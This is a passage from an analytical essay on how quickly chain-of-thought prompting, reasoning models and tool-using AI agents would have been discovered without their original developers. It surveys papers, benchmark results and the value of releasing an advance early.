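Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% therefore raises the overall accuracy from 59% to 95%. Gwern guesses that a model answering directly might need to be more than ten times as large to improve that much. The calculation assumes the model never corrects its mistakes, which was roughly true of GPT-3. When the research group EleutherAI had GPT-3 work through nested functions one step at a time, a single wrong step often carried through to the final answer.

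The written steps also have to be easier for the model than the original problem. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (Akyürek and Akyürek, 2022) tested a relative of GPT-3 on addition. Writing out each column did not help when the numbers were written normally, perhaps because the model had already learned to add them another way. When commas separated the digits, the ordinary prompt failed and the written steps helped a lot. Most of the benefit came from having the model record each digit and carry.

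### Found within weeks of a capable model

The idea of having a program show its working is older than GPT-3. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations and trained a network to produce an explanation before choosing an answer. They had to train the network because no language model of the time could learn the task from a few examples in a prompt.

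OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving outsiders access to it on 11 June. AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model makes up the story as the player types, soon offered a GPT-3 version. According to Gwern, players and other early users found in July that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, but could often do it if a character in a fictional dialogue worked through the problem step by step. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several threads from the message board 4chan and two posts dated 17 July by the Twitter user kleptid. The idea lag after outsiders got access to a capable model was therefore about five weeks.

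The story reached a wide audience in April 2026, when The Atlantic published *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI ‘Reasoning’* by Alex Reisner. Like Gwern, Reisner dates the discovery to 2020, but he credits 4chan, while Gwern also credits people who used GPT-3 directly through OpenAI. The two accounts may not be independent, since Gwern had collected the surviving screenshots.

Some retellings get the dates wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, dates the players' discovery to 2022 and the Google paper to January 2024, both about two years too late. The error matters because Google's paper appeared in January 2022, so players who made the discovery later that year would have come second.

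Other users also described the method in 2020. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson (2020) led GPT-3 through adding up a list of numbers. One copy of the model took the first number off the list, and another kept the running total. Robertson called the idea unoriginal but knew of no earlier implementation. In an undated post, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, another user reached the same technique by thinking about what a teacher would ask of a student.

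Many of these users read the same forums, so they were not fully independent, and they all depended on GPT-3. The next model of similar size that the public could use, Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21, came out in August 2021. Without any of the July 2020 users, somebody else would probably have found the method within weeks. If GPT-3 had not existed, the discovery would probably have taken at least another year, perhaps longer, since AI21 was following OpenAI's example.

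### Eighteen months to a well-known paper

In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell turned these experiments into a more general method. Earlier users had guided the model by hand, but they argued that a fixed phrase would often be enough, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also warned against letting the model answer too early, because it would then use the remaining text to justify that answer.

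They did not measure whether such phrases made answers more accurate. Their only accuracy tests were on translation. In their one arithmetic example, they asked the model for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. The model split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

Three teams then published evidence that written steps helped, within about three months in the autumn of 2021. In September Gabriel Recchia trained a small model on 200 worked examples of long division, and it then found the correct remainder more than 80% of the time. In October Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, the word problems on which researchers later tested PAL. A model they trained to write out its solutions solved 20.6% of the problems, while one trained to give only the answer solved 5.2%.

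In November Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google published a method they called the scratchpad. They mostly trained models to write out intermediate results, but they also tried prompting alone. On a task that involved evaluating polynomials, a prompt with worked examples raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. This was essentially chain-of-thought prompting, two months before Wei's paper. But the two papers were not independent discoveries, because Maarten Bosma, a Google researcher, co-wrote both.

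Wei and colleagues posted the first version of their chain-of-thought paper on 28 January 2022. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the prompt did not need worked examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Reynolds and McDonell had proposed almost the same instruction 15 months earlier, so the idea came well before the demonstration. Akyürek and Akyürek found that the instruction failed on their addition problems.

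In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak treats the gap between GPT-3 and Wei's paper as a warning about AI safety. If researchers can take a year and a half to learn what a public model can do, testing a model before release may not reveal all its abilities. The warning is reasonable, but the delay was somewhat shorter than it looks, because players had noticed the ability within weeks and the GPT-3 model with the best results in Wei's paper did not exist in 2020.

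### What Wei's team added

Wei's team wrote eight solved problems with their working and used them as examples for four of the five sets of mathematics problems they tested. They compared the results with those from the same examples without the working. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that several models solved.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
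| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | about 7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous best result of 55%, which OpenAI had achieved by training GPT-3 on thousands of problems and adding a second model to check its answers. The PaLM result was not in the January version of Wei's paper because Google did not announce PaLM until April. The most impressive demonstration therefore came about 21 months after the players' discovery, not 18.

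Chain-of-thought prompting made the small models slightly worse, and they wrote fluent steps that did not make sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear at around 100 billion parameters, but that figure is rough, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score. The need for a large model helps explain why nobody had found the method earlier. GPT-2, the largest model OpenAI had released before GPT-3, had only 1.5 billion parameters, so anyone who tried the method on it would probably have given up.

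The team also tested other explanations for the gain:

- To find out whether the model only needed more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering. This did not help.
- To find out whether the steps merely reminded the model of relevant facts, they had it give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. This did not help either.
- To find out whether an equation would do as well, they had it write only the equation. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K.

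The benefit did not depend on who wrote the examples. Three members of the team each wrote their own solutions, and all three versions clearly beat the ordinary prompt. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that reached the correct answer and found the reasoning sound in 48.

Wei and colleagues' other lasting contribution was the name "chain of thought", which they chose over "explanation" or "solution" partly because explanations usually come after an answer. Earlier, Gwern had called the method an inner monologue, Reynolds and McDonell had written about serialising reasoning, and Nye's team had used the word "scratchpad".

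### Discovery or demonstration?

The argument for dating the discovery to July 2020 is that the players had the whole method. They took an existing model, had it write out steps before its answer, and saw that it was right more often. Some users measured the improvement. Gwern's directory includes a 2020 entry by a user named Brockman whose title gives a score of 69% on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI had reported about 49% for GPT-3, no better than guessing.

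The argument for Wei's team is that the early users may have been doing much of the reasoning themselves. Robertson corrected the model when it made mistakes, and once had to explain that 0 plus 4 is not 5. When the model added 455 and 38, it gave 483 instead of 493 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. A reader of Robertson's post remarked that such experiments look most impressive when it is hard to see how much work the human is doing. Others tried and failed to get similar results in AI Dungeon. A sceptic in 2020 could therefore reasonably have doubted that the model was solving anything.

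Wei's team removed this doubt by fixing the prompt in advance and letting the model work alone on problems it had not seen. This answered an objection to the players' claim without replacing that claim, so it is most accurate to say that the players discovered the method and Wei's team demonstrated it.

It is less clear whether the players influenced the demonstration. Reynolds and McDonell cited kleptid and Robertson, and Wei's team cited Reynolds and McDonell when discussing how much results vary with the prompt, so the idea could have reached Wei's team that way. But Wei and colleagues present their method as a combination of Ling's and Cobbe's worked solutions with ordinary prompting, and those sources would have been enough. Having a model show its working is also an obvious thing to try on mathematics problems. Rumours later circulated that people who knew about the method had kept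 it quiet, but any such effort had little chance of success because Gwern had described the method on a public web page.

Without Wei's team, the demonstration would probably have come two to six months later. The strongest reason is that the training problems in GSM8K came with worked solutions. Researchers often build prompts by copying a few problems from a test's training set, so anyone who did this with GSM8K on a large model would have been using chain-of-thought prompting, even if they hadn't thought of the idea. Wei's team tested prompts made this way and found that they worked about as well as the ones the team had written. Nye's team also already had a positive result.

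Several other teams were close. In 2021 and early 2022 they were prompting models to explain their answers, but they usually asked for the explanation after the answer, because they wanted to help people understand the answer. Wei's tests show that this order does not improve accuracy, so these teams might have taken longer to find the method than their work on explanations suggests. If we remove all of Google, a delay of six months to a year seems more likely, with OpenAI and outside users of GPT-3 as the main candidates to find the method instead.

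### From prompts to trained reasoning

A prompt can only bring out reasoning that a model is already capable of. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published STaR, a way for a model to improve by training on its own reasoning. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
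3. For the other problems, the program gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks it to try again.
4. The program trains the model on all the successful reasoning.

Zelikman's team used a 6-billion-parameter model that gained almost nothing on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting alone. STaR raised the model's score to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when it was trained only on final answers. The scale at which written reasoning starts to help therefore depends on how the model was trained. STaR cited Wei's paper, which had appeared two months earlier, so it was a rapid extension, not a separate discovery.

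On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. In these, o1 could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. OpenAI reported that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem.

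The earlier calculation shows why noticing mistakes matters so much. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time also corrects half of its errors, its accuracy per step rises to 95%. Its chance of getting all five steps right in a five-step problem rises from 59% to 77%, and for 50 steps the chance rises from about 0.5% to 8%.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and the full version, R1, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described its model Kimi k1.5 within days of R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the same AIME problems, and k1.5 solved 77.5%.

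OpenAI had not published its training method and had hidden most of o1's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek and Moonshot had to work out much of the method themselves. They arrived at similar methods, which mainly rewarded the model for reaching a correct final answer. Neither company relied on an elaborate search through possible steps or a second model to grade each step, though many researchers had expected a reasoning model to need one or the other. DeepSeek tried both techniques and reported little success.

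DeepSeek's version has the model write a group of answers to each problem. A program gives answer i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and then compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. In an experiment that started from a model with no examples of long reasoning, this raised accuracy on the AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%.

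### The help that comes from knowing it can be done

As far as is known, DeepSeek and Moonshot independently found the simpler training method used for R1 and k1.5. This was a simultaneous discovery, and without DeepSeek a published method of this kind would have arrived only days later. But both companies had already seen o1, so neither discovered that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model. The four months between o1 and R1 show how long it took to reproduce a known result, which is usually less than the time needed to find it.

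Knowing that something is possible helps because it tells researchers when to persist. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that a method can work at all, and that if it can, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of success. After five failures, the team should lower its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8⁵) / (0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7) ≈ 0.12

Many teams would stop after five failed attempts, but a team that has seen a rival succeed knows that the method works and has good reason to try again. A manager is also more likely to pay for a large training run when the result is not in doubt. OpenAI had published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning and charts showing steady improvement, which gave its rivals some idea of what to aim for.

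The same problem affects Kojima's paper and STaR, since both were informed by Wei's results, which showed that written reasoning could work. It hardly affects the AI Dungeon players, who had no such result to follow. Their five weeks are therefore better evidence than DeepSeek's four months of how easy the idea was to find.

Some of DeepSeek's work did come before o1. In February 2024 it published its method of comparing groups of answers, which it used to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Researchers at Google DeepMind were also close. A week after OpenAI announced o1, they posted a paper on using reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their own mistakes, and they must have done most of the work before the announcement. But their model made only two attempts at each problem and did not produce long chains of thought.

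These projects suggest that a convincing reasoning model would have come six to 18 months later without OpenAI's work on o1. Six months is plausible because DeepSeek finished a much stronger base model in December 2024 and already had a suitable way to train it. Eighteen months allows for DeepSeek and Google seeing modest gains, as they had before, and using their computing power for something else. A much longer delay is unlikely because such models were becoming more valuable. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

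## Tool-using agents

In December 2021, OpenAI had a working tool-using agent, a language model that acts in a loop. By February 2023, at least ten teams had published systems in which a language model used tools, but agents that people could rely on for long tasks did not arrive until about 2025.

### How the loop works

Suppose someone asks an agent how many years older the library is than the museum in Marlow Bay, an invented town. The software gives the model the question, an instruction to reason before each action, and descriptions of a search engine and a calculator.

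| Step | Reasoning the model writes | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs both opening dates | Search "Marlow Bay library" | The library opened in 1904 |
| 2 | It still needs the museum's date | Search "Marlow Bay museum" | The museum moved to Harbour Street in 1962 |
| 3 | A move is not an opening | Search "Marlow Bay museum founded" | The museum opened in 1931 |
| 4 | It can now subtract the dates | Calculate 1931 − 1904 | 27 |
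| 5 | It has the answer | Finish with "27 years" | The loop ends |

A program that searched only once would have had no chance to recover from the misleading date in step 2.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe the loop mathematically. At step t, the model has a context made up of everything it has seen and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as a search result, and each a is an action. The model acts as a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct also counts a written thought as an action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it is added to the context the model reads at the next step.

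The model only produces text. Ordinary software finds the tool call in that text, runs it, adds the result to the context and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The prompt supplies the task, the list of tools and the format, often with a few worked examples. Training determines how well the model reads results, detects mistakes and stays on task. Some developers train the model on examples of tool use.

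### From training to prompting

The first systems depended heavily on that extra training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, for up to 100 actions per question. An ordinary language model would not have known the browser's commands, so they trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers to train a reward model. The best system answered each question 64 times and kept the answer with the highest reward. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This was good evidence that the loop worked, but the method required a lot of human work and computation.

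A month later, Google described a similar loop in *LaMDA* (2022). This chatbot could consult a search engine, a calculator and a translator, and the first word of its output determined whether the software sent the rest to the tools or to the user. In one conversation, its draft reply falsely claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. After two searches, the model replaced this with a correct statement about her earlier work in Japanese flower arranging. Google trained LaMDA's tool use on 40,000 annotated turns of dialogue. Collecting these probably took more than a month, so Google likely had the idea before WebGPT appeared.

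In spring 2022 three more teams connected language models to tools. In Google's SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), a language model chose among skills a robot had already learned. The team found that a better language model improved the robot's performance with no other changes.

At the Israeli company AI21, Karpas, Abend and colleagues designed a router that sends each request to a suitable tool (*MRKL Systems*, 2022). With prompting alone, the model often passed the wrong numbers to the calculator, so they trained it for this step. After training on one-digit sums, it could pass nine-digit sums to the calculator without error. But a version trained on numerals succeeded only 16% of the time when the numbers were written as words.

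The third system, TALM, also relied on training. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), its developers fine-tuned the T5 model and repeatedly added the tool tasks the model had completed to the training set.

ReAct and Self-Ask showed in October 2022 that a few examples in a prompt could replace this training. PAL and Program of Thoughts did the same for Python programs in November. In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) returned to training, but with examples the model produced itself. In March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call other companies' services. At about the same time, two independent developers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which ran GPT-4 in a loop. By April, *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) included many of these systems.

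| Date | System | Tools | How the model learned to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Web browser | Training on human examples and preferences |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Search, calculator, translator | Training on annotated dialogue |
| April 2022 | SayCan | Robot skills | Prompting, with separately trained skills |
| May 2022 | MRKL | Calculator, databases, other models | Training a router |
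| May 2022 | TALM | Search, calculator | Training partly on its own tool use |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Wikipedia, a game, an online shop | Prompting |
| October 2022 | Self-Ask | Web search | Prompting |
| November 2022 | PAL, Program of Thoughts | Python | Prompting |
| February 2023 | Toolformer | Search, calculator, calendar and others | Training on its own useful tool calls |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Other companies' services | Prompting a trained assistant |
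| March–April 2023 | AutoGPT, BabyAGI | Various, including search and files | Prompting GPT-4 |

### ReAct and Self-Ask

The ReAct and Self-Ask papers went online within days of each other, and the ReAct paper does not cite Self-Ask. Both methods show a model a few examples in which it writes a step, waits for a search result and continues. Both also build on chain-of-thought prompting, so they share a source even if neither team knew of the other's work.

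Ofir Press, then at the University of Washington, and his colleagues developed Self-Ask while studying what they called the compositionality gap. A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, but fail to give the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right but the combined question wrong, and finds that newer models have it too. Self-Ask has the model write follow-up questions, and the software sends each one to a search engine.

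ReAct is more general, because its thoughts can take any form and its actions don't have to be searches. Yao and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER, a set of claims to check. They also used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

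| Test | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct | Trained system used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld | Not tested | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | Not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better without tools. The researchers read a sample of its failed attempts with ReAct and found no invented facts, which had caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone. Reasoning errors caused 47% of the sampled ReAct failures, including cases in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, and searches that found nothing useful caused another 23%. Combining ReAct with a majority vote over several chains of thought raised the score to 35.1%.

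The results for the game and the shop were more impressive, since a prompt with one or two examples beat systems trained on thousands. However, the 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that success in ALFWorld came mainly from examples that closely resembled the task, and that even using synonyms could affect the results. This weakens the case that ReAct's particular way of mixing thoughts and actions was hard to replace, but not the case for the loop itself.

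Self-Ask did less well when a rival team's paper, *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (2022), tested it on HotpotQA with a GPT-3.5 model and a different search engine. Self-Ask answered 25.2% of questions correctly, or 28.6% with an improved prompt, while the same model without search answered 28.3%. The rival team's own method, in which an ordinary program controlled the order of searches and summaries, reached 51.4%. The team had designed its method with this test in mind, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the software around the model mattered.

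A third version of reasoning with searches followed in December 2022. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) used each new sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query. For example, to find where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the model first had to learn that Mack Rides had built it. The paper discusses both ReAct and Self-Ask, so it is not clear evidence of another independent discovery. But three teams were working on the same kind of question, so the search version of the loop would hardly have been delayed without ReAct, though the loop's use in games and shops could have taken longer.

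### PAL and Program of Thoughts

PAL and Program of Thoughts are a closer match. They appeared within a week of each other, the first from Carnegie Mellon University and the second mainly from the University of Waterloo. The two methods scored nearly the same on GSM8K and solved 61.2% and 61.8%, respectively, of a harder version with large numbers. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, also compared them on four other sets of word problems. Program of Thoughts scored about six points higher on two sets and almost the same on the others. The teams used different example problems, so these results do not show that either method was better.

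The two teams even ran the same check, replacing meaningful variable names, such as "bagel_cost", with single letters. The share of problems solved fell by 11 points for one team and 13 for the other. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) also had the model work out the result of its program without running it. The model solved only 23% of GSM8K this way, so most of the benefit came from having a computer run the program.

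Only Chen's team sometimes returned the program's result to the model, which is one turn of the agent loop. In one problem, the program calculated that two trains would meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the model then had to convert this into a time of day. Gao's team noted that software could run a program piece by piece and give the model each result, but the team ran each program only once.

Each paper describes the other as related work from the same period, and the teams' different tests and examples support this. But the teams shared more than Codex, since both cite ReAct and Binder, an earlier method for answering questions about tables.

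### Why early agents were unreliable

Developers of early systems often had to limit the number of steps. LaMDA could make at most four queries in Google's example, and ReAct stopped after seven steps on HotpotQA because more steps did not help. Toolformer could make only one tool call per question, since it might otherwise have kept calling tools without answering.

Toolformer nevertheless showed that a fairly small model could learn when a tool would help. Schick and colleagues had a model with 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, then ran the calls. They kept a call if

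L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the following text when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the better of its scores with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is the smallest improvement worth keeping. For example, the result of 400 ÷ 1,400 helps the model predict the next part of a sentence stating that 29% of participants passed a test. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on text that included the useful calls.

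The trained model solved 40.4% of the problems in one arithmetic test, compared with 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times as large. On a trivia test it scored 48.8%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3, partly because it could not try a second search when the first failed. It also could not use one tool's result as the input to another, because its training examples never showed this.

AutoGPT had no such restriction. Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer in Edinburgh, uploaded it on 30 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), about two weeks after GPT-4's release. A user could enter a goal, such as a week's meal plan, and the software repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to plan tasks and carry them out. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub give stars to projects they like, and AutoGPT had more than 100,000 by 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. That was more than the programming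 language Go had.

Part of the appeal was that anyone with access to the model could run the code and watch it pursue a goal with little help. But GitHub stars measure interest, not successful use, and Sequoia's article said it was unclear how useful AutoGPT was for real tasks. IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* describes BabyAGI as more an educational sandbox than a product for everyday work.

The software was not the difficult part. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* found AutoGPT's main loop fairly simple, with a starting prompt, a set of actions, a message history and a workspace for files. The problem was that small errors add up over a long task, as they do in a chain of thought. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without an error falls to 50% when the number of steps reaches

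n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about an even chance of completing 14 steps without an error. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138, so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks about ten times as long. An agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, but early agents often failed to notice theirs. GPT-4's standard version could also read only about 8,000 tokens at once, so on a long task the software had to leave out or shorten much of the record of the agent's earlier work.

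### Was the missing ingredient the idea or the model?

Programming became the best test of this question, because an agent can run its code and see whether it works. In October 2023 researchers mainly at Princeton, including Yao of ReAct and Press of Self-Ask, released SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. At first the best model, without an agent loop, solved only about 2% of the problems.

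The same group's SWE-agent, released in April 2024, shows how much good software could improve a model's results. GPT-4 solved about 1.3% of the problems when a program selected files for it and it had to write the fix in one go. With SWE-agent's loop and commands designed for a language model, it solved about 12.5%. Useful agents therefore took longer to arrive partly because nobody had yet designed good software for them.

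Better models made a larger difference. In March 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of tasks that took skilled people around 50 minutes. For the original GPT-4, the equivalent task length was about five minutes. Most of the tasks involved software, and both models ran in similar loops. In July 2025 the SWE-agent researchers released a new agent with about 100 lines of code. With a newer model, it solved about 65% of a checked subset of SWE-bench. The much more elaborate SWE-agent had solved about 22% of the same subset with GPT-4.

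The main thing missing was thus a model that could keep working productively, not the idea of a loop. Part of the change came from reinforcement learning. Companies had begun to train models on long tasks whose results software could check, which let the models practise recovering from mistakes. Nakano and colleagues had already applied reinforcement learning to a browsing agent in 2021, but with GPT-3 the benefit was modest. By 2025, models could also read far more text at once.

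Once the models were good enough, three companies introduced similar products within about four months. Anthropic previewed Claude Code on 24 February 2025, OpenAI released Codex CLI on 16 April, and Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June. Each lets a programmer describe a task in a terminal, where the agent reads and edits files and runs commands. By late 2026 the best agents often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

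These products were not independent discoveries, since each company could see what the others had released, and the start-up Cognition had announced a coding agent, Devin, in March 2024. But OpenAI could not have built its product from nothing in the seven weeks after Claude Code came out. Several companies were already developing at least the capable models that these products needed.

### How an early library or test could matter

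A simple loop can still have a large effect if many people copy it. LangChain, an open-source library that Harrison Chase started in October 2022, soon included ready-made versions of ReAct, Self-Ask and MRKL. Sequoia Capital credits LangChain with popularising agents. Thousands of programmers could try an agent without reading the papers, and their complaints gave AI companies early evidence of what needed fixing. ReAct's loop also lasted. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on language models for industrial 3D printing, sets out the same cycle of thought, action and observation.

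A widely used test may matter more than a library. SWE-bench gave companies a shared, difficult target when many were still comparing models on short programming puzzles. Without it, they might have been slower to start training models for longer tasks. If so, the Princeton researchers were harder to replace than they seem from the ReAct paper alone.

Companies selling programming tools had their own reasons to measure whether models could fix real software, and plenty of code to test them on. AutoGPT had an enormous following in 2023 but was still unreliable, so popularity is poor evidence of progress. A library or test could plausibly have brought useful agents forward by a few months, but probably not by years.

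### How long agents would have waited

The ranges below are judgements based on these dates.

| Advance | Removed from history | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of the loop | The WebGPT team | No more than about a month |
| Idea of a prompted loop with searches | The ReAct team | Days |
| Convincing demonstration of a prompted loop on several kinds of task | The ReAct team | Two to six months |
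| Reliable use in programming | The ReAct paper | None to three months |
| Reliable use in programming | The Princeton researchers' work on ReAct, SWE-bench and SWE-agent | One to six months |
| Reliable use in programming | Any one leading AI company | Two to six months |

LaMDA limits how long the original loop could have been delayed without ReAct, and Self-Ask does the same for the version that needs only a prompt and a search engine. A broader demonstration would have taken longer because someone had to apply prompting to tasks other than answering questions. Google's Inner Monologue had already returned the results of a robot's actions to a language model in July 2022, and Yao and colleagues built on it. By March 2023, GPT-4 and ChatGPT plugins would have made the experiment obvious, even to people who had never heard of ReAct.

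Reliable tool use depended mostly on models that could sustain a long task, and these would have arrived at about the same time without ReAct. No improvement to the agent loop would have been enough without them. The estimated range for the delay without a leading company is longer than the seven weeks between Claude Code and Codex CLI, because OpenAI may have hurried after seeing a competitor's product. Removing a company would also have removed its models, which other firms' coding tools often used.

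## What can still differ when the lag is short

Most of the estimated lags for the four advances range from a few days to three years. A short lag limits how much anyone gained by having the idea early, but the way the idea first appeared can still have effects after rivals have caught up.

### What being early is worth

The value of being early is the lag in months multiplied by what the advance is worth per month. If a team releases a programming tool worth $2 million a month to its users three months before a rival would have released an equally good one, it adds $6 million over those three months and nothing afterward.

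Now suppose that the first tool becomes the standard and is better than the rival's would have been by d a month. If people go on using it for T months after the rival would have appeared, the team adds

L × v + T × d

If d is only $100,000, or 5% of the tool's value, ten years of use add $12 million, twice the value of being early. If the first tool is worse than the rival's by the same amount, the team does $6 million of harm overall despite its head start.

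An early release can also attract investment or determine who controls a technology. The table uses invented figures to add one effect at a time to the original $6 million.

| Further effect of the early release | Assumption | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a standard | The tool is 5% better than the rival's for ten years | $12 million more |
| Attracts investment | Later tools worth $20 million a month arrive half a month sooner | $10 million more |
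| Decides who controls the technology | A 10% chance of changing which company is in charge for ten years, when the two would charge users $1 million a month more or less | $12 million more or less |

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, applies similar arithmetic to the whole future. If all progress happens a little sooner, by a time δt, and humanity's end date stays fixed, the benefit is roughly

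(value per year at the end − value per year now) × δt

This does not grow with the length of the future, whereas a permanent improvement does. Ord adds that a permanent speed-up is worth much less if someone else would soon have caused it anyway, since causing it first only brings it forward. Farming is probably an example, since it began independently in at least five parts of the world.

An earlier advance can also do net harm. Suppose life is worth 100 units a year now and 300 a year at humanity's end. Moving all progress forward by a year gains 200 units if the end date is fixed. If faster progress brings the end a year closer, for example through a dangerous invention, the same shift loses 100 units. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The value of an early AI advance therefore depends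 partly on whether it brings a danger forward.

### How much ChatGPT's release changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka guessed that it had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment. Paul Christiano called this unreasonable, but they disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept.

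Habryka checked the $10 billion figure by assuming that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT for 8–20% of that. Another participant thought the investment totals were inflated. A company that invested $50 billion in a year and spent a third of it on salaries would have to hire about 55,000 people, when the largest technology companies employed 100,000 to 200,000. They guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. An extra $10 billion would be 20% of that smaller total, but it would also be harder to believe.

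Christiano then guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by one or two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, the effect would be less than a week. If progress rose in proportion to spending, that one-year increase would save between one and two and a half weeks, so Christiano was assuming diminishing returns on extra spending.

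Christiano thought that, overall, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16. Habryka expected the new money to do three to five times as much for AGI as ordinary AI investment, and he saw some chance that the release had greatly intensified competition. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so much of Habryka's estimate depends on that competition. He also worried that a race between Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors.

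All these numbers are guesses, but Christiano thought his own research from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, which is less than even the lower range. He thought ChatGPT's ease of use mattered so much because most people had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He expected them to notice no later than the release of GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT's. If he was right, putting a chat window on a free website mattered more than several years of research, even though it brought public awareness forward by only a few months.

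### Why separate effects can exceed the total

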